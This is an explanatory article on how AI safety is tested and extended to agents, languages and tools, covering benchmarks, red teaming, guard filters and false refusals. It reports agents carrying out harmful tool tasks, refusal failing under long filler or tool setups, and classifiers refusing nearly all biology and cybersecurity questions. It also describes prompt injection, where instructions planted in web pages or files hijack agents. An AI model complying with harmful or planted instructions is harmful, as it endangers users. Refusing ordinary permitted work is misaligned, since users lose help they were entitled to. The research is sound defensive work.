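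Each task has a checklist for scoring the agent's actions, which covers whether it called the right tools in the right order and with the right arguments. A judge model decides only narrow points, such as whether an email is on topic. An agent that starts a task and then stops gets partial credit. The table shows results for 2024 models on undisguised requests.

| Model | Refused | Harm score | Score on harmless versions |
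|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1% | 82.2% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.0% | 62.5% | 79.9% |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 48.4% | 89.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.4% | 15.7% | 64.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 13.5% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.9% | 3.1% | 42.7% |

The last column leaves out refusals, so it shows how well each model could do this kind of work. Llama 3.1 8B was the safest model in the table but also the least able, and it may become less safe if its skills improve.

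AgentHarm extended testing to models that use tools, but as in the early data, all its requests are in English and the user sends only one message.

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of filler to the easiest AgentHarm tasks. GPT-4.1 nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and fell to 10% according to the paper's abstract, but to half its original level according to the results section. GPT-5 refused most requests at every length.

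Neither change is clearly about safety. GPT-4.1 nano's score on harmless tasks halved over the same range, so some of its new refusals may come from confusion. Grok 4 Fast refused less but also became unable to finish the tasks, including harmless ones. Evaluations of agents therefore need to measure ability as well as refusal rates.

When an agent operates a computer through its screen, the user's instruction may look harmless and the harm may appear only as the agent works. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) tested such tasks. Agents that ran on a single model, except for the Claude models, went ahead with every task. Agents that combined a model with a separate software framework went ahead with about 95% or more, however well the underlying model had been safety-tuned. These figures are on the high side, because a task counted if the agent proceeded in any of three runs, and an agent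 that proceeds may still do no damage.

### Instructions planted in web pages and files

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts an instruction in a web page, email or file, and the model follows it as if it came from the user, who may have no way to notice. *PhantomLint* (2025) is a tool for finding hidden instructions that alter how a model processes a document but leave it looking unchanged to a person.

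The weakness arises because the user's request and the contents of a web page both reach the language model as text. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo* that a model has no formal way to tell instructions from data. A cost model has the same difficulty. A bank transfer is correct if the user asked for it and harmful if the instruction came from a web page, so the label depends on who wrote the instruction, a distinction that single questions from users can't teach.

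AgentDojo has four simulated settings: office work, team chat, travel booking and online banking. Its 97 ordinary tasks are combined with planted instructions to make 629 test cases. In one travel case, the user wants the cheapest top-rated hotel in London, and a planted instruction specifies the most expensive one in Paris. At the end, the benchmark checks what has changed in the simulated accounts instead of using a judge model, which a planted instruction could also mislead.

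Even without an attack, every 2024 model solved fewer than 66% of the tasks. Attacks on the best agents succeeded less than 25% of the time, and 8% of the time when a separate detector checked for planted instructions. More capable models were generally easier to attack, because weaker ones often failed to carry out the planted instruction even when they tried.

Newer benchmarks are harder. AgentDyn, a 2026 test that *StepGuard* (2026) describes, has longer tasks and includes helpful third-party instructions. An agent that ignored every instruction in its data would do well on AgentDojo but probably fail some of AgentDyn's tasks.

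The other change is to use human attackers, who can adapt. In a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered tool use, coding and computer use. To succeed, an attacker generally had to make the agent do something harmful and also make its final message look normal to the user. Scoring only the final message would therefore miss most of the 8,648 successful attacks.

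Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, at 8.5%. These rates aren't directly comparable to AgentDojo's 25%, which is the share of cases in which an attack works. The competition's rates are per attempt, and they include many attempts that participants never submitted for judging. An attacker with a 0.5% chance per attempt would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 independent attempts.

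The competition, however, made things easier for attackers than real life usually does. Attackers could read the whole conversation before writing the planted text and knew exactly which action they needed to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. The models date from late 2025, and the researchers plan to repeat the competition because fixed sets of attacks go out of date quickly.

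### Does refusal learned in chat carry over to agents?

Refusal training carries over in part to agents that use tools, and the size of the loss depends on the model and on how developers set up the agent. Andriushchenko and colleagues found a moderate loss in 2024 by rewriting some of their agent tasks as plain questions that needed no tools. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of the plain questions and 50.0% of the agent tasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 95.5% and 88.6%.

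Two studies from autumn 2026 found larger losses in open models. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) kept the wording of the AgentHarm requests the same and changed the setup around them one step at a time. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model refused.

| Model | Ordinary chat | Told it is an agent, no tools | Tools available, told to reply in words | Told to use the tools |
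|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

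Telling a model that it was an agent made little difference to how often it refused. Refusals fell once the relevant tools were available, even though the instructions still asked for a reply in words. The researchers used a judge model to score responses for the first two columns and looked for the harmful tool calls in the others, so the columns are not fully comparable. But a model that tried to comply and made the tool call incorrectly would presumably count as refusing, which would make the drop in refusals look smaller than it was.

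Rodríguez and colleagues also found that the models' internal signal marking a request as harmful was still clear when tools were available, but it had to be much stronger before the model refused. As with requests in other languages, the models seem to have the information they need to refuse but don't always use it.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured the loss only on requests that a model had already refused in chat. Their measure is

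$$\frac{\text{requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call}}{\text{requests refused in chat}}$$

Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat. When it had tools, about 150 of those 289 (52%) led to an unsafe call. The corresponding share was 29% for Mistral 7B, 23% for Llama 3.1 70B, 13% for Gemma 3 27B and 10% for Command R 7B. The prompts with tools named specific tools and the chat prompts did not, so the wording may explain some of the difference. Cartagena and Teixeira tested prompts with and without tool names and found a significant difference for only one of their six models, GPT-5.2.

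There is also good evidence that models keep much of their refusal training and need only a reminder to apply it. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, a system prompt with explicit safety rules cut Gemma 3's rate from 25% to 3% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 37% to 11%, though Qwen3-14B's fell only from 63% to 39%. A short instruction to refuse illegal requests raised GPT-4o's refusal rate on AgentHarm from 48.9% to 82.6%.

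*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports an even larger effect. In its basic set-up, GPT-4o and GPT-5 agents never refused a harmful task. They refused more than 90% after the researchers added a safety check and made refusal one of the actions an agent could choose, and they still completed 93% and 99% of harmless tasks. The initial refusal rate of zero is hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's 48.9% on AgentHarm and GPT-5's high refusal rate in Hadeliya and colleagues' tests. The most likely reason is that the basic set-up gave the agents no proper way to decline, in which case the result reflects the software around the models more than their training.

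A low rate of unsafe tool calls doesn't always mean that refusal has carried over to tool use. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of harmful interactions under a neutral system prompt, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. But it used no tools in 74% of those interactions. Among interactions with at least one tool call, all six models were safe only 11% to 24% of the time. Command R 7B shows the same pattern in Gupta and colleagues' data. It called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also called tools for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama 3.1 70B.

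Declining to use a tool is often the right response to a harmful request, so this caution has some value, but it may disappear when developers train a model to use tools more readily. Gupta and colleagues' attempts to fix the problem inside the models suggest that a model's general caution about using tools is hard to separate from its judgement of which requests are harmful. Restoring the internal refusal signal to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all. Strengthening the signal until unsafe calls almost disappeared also suppressed harmless tool use or made the model's answers worse.

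## How have developers widened their coverage, and at what cost?

When red teaming exposes a failure in a new setting, developers can train the model on that setting or put a filter around the model. Large developers now do both. Either can make the assistant refuse more harmless requests. Llama 3 is a useful example because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes Meta's data, filters and tests together.

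### Planning prompts on a grid

Meta based Llama 3's risk categories on a list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry group, and tested the model on each category in each language and capability. For each category, people wrote adversarial prompts, some disguised, and borderline prompts, such as a question about how to "steal the spotlight" from a friend.

A grid makes empty combinations easy to spot but spreads the prompts thinly. If Meta had split the 4,000 prompts for one language evenly among 13 categories, then into adversarial and borderline prompts, then into single prompts and conversations, each group would have had about 77 prompts. A model that passed all 77 could still have a true failure rate of almost 4%.

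Meta's results by category suggest that it counted few violations. Depending on where Meta placed its filter, English privacy violations fell by 40% or 60%, and self-harm violations by 31% or 62%. Starting counts of 5 and 13 would produce those percentages, and a starting count of 17 or fewer could produce each category's figures. Larger counts could produce the same percentages, but probably not in every category. If there were only five privacy violations at the start, a single answer would change the reduction by 20 percentage points.

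### Native speakers and specialists

Native speakers wrote test prompts for each language that Llama 3 supports, and Meta sometimes added translations from English. Meta then added adversarial and borderline training data in steps, checking both the violation rate and the false refusal rate. Some languages benefited from safety data in other languages, while others needed more of their own. Meta did not publish the amounts of data, so other developers can copy the procedure but not the proportions.

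The vendors who wrote safety data for Meta made errors, particularly where a safety policy was subtle, and Meta built AI tools to help check their work. Meta concluded that the quality of safety data mattered more than the quantity. Child-safety experts also red-teamed the model, and Meta used their findings to extend its tests.

Anthropic's policy experts have limited time, so they describe a simulated user's character, aims and tactics, and a Claude model plays that user. The company's new tests on influence operations generate 160 conversations from 16 such scenarios. They include tasks that look ordinary, such as debugging code or editing copy, and the simulated user reveals the deception gradually.

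### Automated red teaming

Meta researchers Ge, Zhou and colleagues made an early attempt to automate whole rounds of red-teaming in *MART* (2023). They began with about 2,400 hand-written prompts, sorted by Llama 2's risk categories and styles of attack, and built an attacker and an assistant from the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. In each round, the attacker wrote new prompts similar to ones that had recently worked, and the assistant answered them. Llama 2's two reward models then scored the answers for safety and helpfulness. The attacker was trained on the prompts that drew unsafe answers, and the assistant on the answers that scored well on both measures.

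The table shows violation rates according to the safety reward model.

| Test prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the same grid | 31.38% | 15.43% | 10.11% | 5.85% | 4.79% |
| Anthropic's adversarial prompts | 26.73% | 15.05% | 9.99% | 7.31% | 6.92% |
| The attacker's own new prompts | – | 29.74% | 31.89% | 20.33% | 10.21% |

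The first round halved the violation rate on the held-out prompts. The fourth cut it by less than a fifth, and made almost no difference on Anthropic's prompts. Ge and colleagues stopped after that round because the attacker's prompts no longer exposed enough failures to train on. They suggest that further progress would need human red-teamers or other methods of attack. The assistant's helpfulness score fell by 3% to 4% between the first round and the last.

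The reward model that graded the tests had also chosen the training answers, so the researchers had people judge the responses too. By human judgment, violations on the held-out prompts fell from 17.2% to 8.0%, a drop of about 54%, compared with 85% by the reward model's scores. The reward model also gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 about half the violation rate that people did, though neither had trained on its scores. It therefore seems to miss some violations in any well-tuned model, at least on these prompts, though the MART model might also have learned to exploit it. On Anthropic's prompts, the reward model instead overstated the MART model's violations.

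MART's attacker model learned to write prompts in the same category and style as the example it received. It could therefore produce more prompts of existing kinds but was unlikely to introduce a new kind. Ge and colleagues also left multi-turn conversations for future work.

For Llama 3, Meta used several automated methods, including Rainbow Teaming, which generates prompts that must differ along chosen dimensions. Meta also rewrote existing prompts to include newly discovered kinds of attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a jailbreak test in which half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to make training data. This is a fairer test than one that uses only the training attacker, though both attackers came from OpenAI and may share blind spots.

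### Training on the new settings

To protect Llama 3 against long prompts filled with examples of unsafe answers, Meta fine-tuned the model on such prompts paired with safe responses. Meta reports that this made the attack largely ineffective, even with 256 unsafe examples, and had little or no effect on false refusals.

That remedy worked on the pattern it targeted, but Lu and colleagues found that ordinary long documents remained a problem for at least one smaller model from the same release, Llama 3.1 8B.

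To limit false refusals, Meta added borderline prompts, paired with useful answers, to the safety data, and used a higher share of them in the more difficult risk areas. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger proportion of safety data than the 70-billion one to be about as safe, and its violations and false refusals were harder to balance. Larger models were better at telling a harmful request from one that only sounded harmful. A developer who tunes a small model with a large model's data mix may therefore get more violations and more false refusals.

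Later work added training for other settings, such as MTSA for conversations and self-distillation for multiple languages. Little of it refits a cost model, which is a learned score for harm, after each round, as Dai and colleagues did. Meta used a reward model to tune Llama 3 but reports no cost model, and MART used the same reward models throughout. For conversations, the nearest equivalents to a cost model are the reward models that HARM and MTSA used. Tests of tool use such as AgentHarm and AgentDojo mostly rely on checklists and rules that someone has to write for each task. None of these projects reports a cost model fitted to labelled conversations or tool traces.

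### Building safety in before tuning

Safety training can also wear off when developers tune a model further on data that contains no safety examples. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *Safety Mid-Training* by teaching safety earlier, in a stage between pretraining and the tuning that produces an assistant.

They took about 185,000 prompts, some harmful and some ordinary. For each one, the untuned model wrote a short document covering the user's aim, the relevant facts and the likely consequences of answering, then wrote out reasoning that led to an answer. A judge model removed poor examples, and the untuned model trained on the rest, about 200 million tokens. The theory is that recognising a harmful request takes the same kind of reasoning as ordinary tasks, so training on ordinary tasks should be less likely to erase that ability.

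The researchers then tuned the models on general data alone and measured the average attack success rate.

| Model | Tuning only | Mid-training, then tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.3% | 11.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.6% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.6% | 5.1% |

The stage at which the data is used also seems to matter. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the model-written reasoning only at the tuning stage, its attack success rate was 22.8%, no better than with ordinary tuning data. When they used the same reasoning for mid-training, the rate was 7.5%.

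Mid-training also raised scores on general tests by up to 29 points before tuning, but any tuning would probably bring much of that gain. After tuning on a balanced mix of examples from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-8B scored 78.1 with mid-training and 78.3 without it. Attacks still succeeded less often with mid-training, at a rate of 3.4% compared with 10.5% without it.

In the same experiment, Zhao and colleagues varied the share of harmful prompts while keeping the total amount of data fixed. When all the prompts were harmful, the attack success rate fell to zero, but false refusals rose sharply and general ability dropped. A share of 25% gave the best balance. The safety tests consisted of direct harmful requests and jailbreak prompts, so it is unclear whether the benefit extends to multi-turn conversations, other languages or tool use.

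### Llama Guard 3

Meta made its guard model, Llama Guard 3, by fine-tuning the smallest Llama 3 model. Its results are now mainly of historical interest because newer guard models have followed, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) has a section on that model's multilingual performance. But few developers have published a breakdown as detailed as Meta's.

Meta scored Llama Guard 3 on precision, the share of flagged responses that were really harmful, and recall, the share of harmful responses that it flagged. The F1 score combines the two:

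$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

| Setting | Precision | Recall | F1 | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.947 | 0.931 | 0.939 | 4.0% |
| Other languages | 0.929 | 0.805 | 0.862 | 3.3% |
| Tool use | 0.774 | 0.884 | 0.825 | 17.6% |

Llama Guard 3 has similar F1 scores for tool use and for languages other than English, but it makes opposite errors. In other languages, it missed almost a fifth of harmful responses and rarely flagged harmless ones. With tools, it flagged more than a sixth of harmless responses. To fix these problems, a developer would need more harmful examples in other languages and more harmless examples of tool use.

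Meta then measured how the guard model changed the violation and false refusal rates of its largest Llama 3 model. It compared a filter on both prompts and responses with a filter on responses alone.

| Language | Violations, both filtered | False refusals, both filtered | Violations, responses only | False refusals, responses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −86% | +102% | −75% | +25% |
| German | −77% | +37% | −60% | +14% |
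| Hindi | −71% | +62% | −54% | +14% |
| Portuguese | −65% | +39% | −57% | +13% |
| Spanish | −60% | +27% | −50% | +10% |
| French | −59% | +29% | −45% | +4% |
| Thai | −51% | +39% | −39% | +8% |
| Italian | −48% | +29% | −34% | +5% |

Filtering responses alone achieved most of the reduction in violations with a much smaller rise in false refusals. This makes sense because a prompt can sound dangerous and still get a harmless answer.

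### Why relative changes need a base rate

All of these percentages are relative to the model without a filter, so they don't show whether the filtered model is safer in English than in French. If the unfiltered model gave harmful answers to 5% of adversarial prompts in English and 1% in French, the filter would lower those rates to 0.7% and 0.41%, and French would still be safer despite the smaller reduction. Similarly, a 102% rise in false refusals adds about one refusal per hundred harmless prompts if the rate starts at 1%, and about twenty if it starts at 20%.

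A filter's effect also depends on how much of the traffic is adversarial. If 1,000 of a million English prompts were adversarial, with a violation rate of 5% and a false refusal rate of 1%, the filter would prevent 43 harmful answers and add about 10,200 false refusals, or roughly 240 for each harmful answer prevented. The real number of false refusals would be much lower, because Meta measured them on borderline prompts and most users' questions are not borderline. Even so, a filter that performs well on a balanced test set can be a nuisance to ordinary users.

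### Prompt Guard and the cost of filters in 2026

To detect attacks on tool-using models, Meta released Prompt Guard, a much smaller classifier that looks for jailbreaks and planted instructions. On attacks like those in its training data, it caught 99.9% of jailbreaks and 99.5% of planted instructions, and wrongly flagged less than 1% of harmless inputs. It caught 97.5% of jailbreaks from a different English source and 91.5% of machine-translated ones, with false alarm rates of 3.9% and 5.3%. It caught only 71.4% of a separate set of instructions planted in third-party text. Meta concluded that Prompt Guard generalises well, which seems fair for jailbreaks but generous for planted instructions, the main threat to an agent that reads web pages and email.

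Filters have become a bigger source of false refusals as models have grown more capable. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how Anthropic's classifiers affected outside tests of Claude Fable 5. The testing company Vals AI reported that the model refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, it refused about 35% of the tasks, and some science questions set off the classifiers. An older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over the refused tasks, so users still got an answer.

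Anthropic at first kept some safeguards invisible to users, and later called that the wrong trade-off. In a statement that thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company said visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false alarms until the classifiers improved.

The false refusal rates in Anthropic's system cards leave out refusals caused by the classifiers and other extra safeguards it uses in production. Anthropic tested Fable 5 without these safeguards and reports that it refused 0.01% of harmless prompts without a system prompt and 0.59% on Anthropic's website. Both sets of figures can be right because the model itself rarely refuses harmless requests, while the product refuses many in a few subjects.

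### Measuring each setting separately

Meta built separate Llama 3 tests for long documents, inputs with many unsafe examples, and web search. In each language, the largest model with Llama Guard was at least as safe as two competing systems. On web search it was much safer than the one rival tested, with slightly more false refusals. On long documents, Llama 3 was safer than both rivals, with fewer false refusals than one and more than the other. Outsiders can't check these results because Meta kept the prompts private and the competitors anonymous. The tool tests covered only search, and the test with many unsafe examples had no harmless prompts, so Meta could not measure false refusals there.

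System cards in 2026 cover more settings. Claude Fable 5.1's results show why single prompts and conversations need separate tests.

| Test | Without a system prompt | On Anthropic's website |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, single prompts with a harmless response | 99.30% | 100% |
| Self-harm, conversations appropriate throughout | 60% (± 14%) | 94% (± 7%) |
| Child safety, single prompts with a harmless response | 99.90% | 99.98% |
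| Child safety, conversations appropriate throughout | 84% (± 6%) | 100% |

Single prompts alone would have made the model look almost perfect on both subjects. Conversations scored worse partly because they were held to a stricter standard, in which one poor reply fails the whole conversation. Some poor replies were also fairly mild. For instance, the model sometimes acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief, but always while discouraging it. Anthropic changed the website's system prompt to address this before launch.

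OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra on difficult conversations drawn from real use, cases involving users under 18, harmful requests that involve tools, and images. Other tests cover jailbreaks over one or several turns, planted instructions, and long simulated conversations about mental health. OpenAI ran most of these tests without its extra safeguards to check the model's own behaviour.

Outside evaluators have also begun to report results by setting. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) ranks seven models separately on standard benchmarks, adversarial attacks, multilingual tests and compliance.

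Developers' figures are hard to compare because they use different units. In its simulated conversations, OpenAI counts the share of replies that are safe, while Anthropic counts the share of conversations that are appropriate throughout. If 97% of replies were safe and failures were independent, 74% of ten-reply conversations would be safe throughout. Results also depend on how many attempts attackers get. On OpenAI's own test of planted instructions, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test by the security company Gray Swan that allowed 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol.

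### More training data or safer systems?

Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, argue that researchers should test whole products, including their tools, users and monitoring, more than models on their own. What a model should write depends on the product, since one that helps novelists may need to write things that a children's maths tutor should not. A safe model can also become dangerous when a developer connects it to payment or code tools. Work they cite has found that defences models learn against single-prompt attacks don't generalise to conversations.

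Their best argument is that if a few users send most of the harmful requests, banning them prevents much of the harm without making the assistant more cautious with everyone else. A company has time to notice a pattern, ban the user and fix the weakness, because many harmful uses take several exchanges and most single answers don't cause immediate disaster. OpenAI does something similar with Astra, which it trained to be more conservative with users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. OpenAI also combines safety signals from several conversations, which could catch a harmful task that a user has split across them.

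System-level safety depends on the layers failing in different ways. Wang and colleagues recommend testing each safeguard on its own, because a filter adds nothing if it catches only what the model would have refused. Llama Guard 3 is a likely example of such overlap. It may share blind spots with the model it protects, because it is a Llama 3 model and Meta used Llama 3 to label some of its training data.

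These measures are also separate from the model, so other people can use it without them. Anthropic's system prompt raised the share of self-harm conversations handled appropriately from 60% to 94%, but a company that builds on the bare model has to write its own. Anyone who downloads an open model can leave out the filters, and can usually undo its refusals with a little further training. Monitoring after the fact is too late when one answer could cause a catastrophe. For those cases, developers still need the model itself to refuse, so they need training data that covers the settings in which people will ask.
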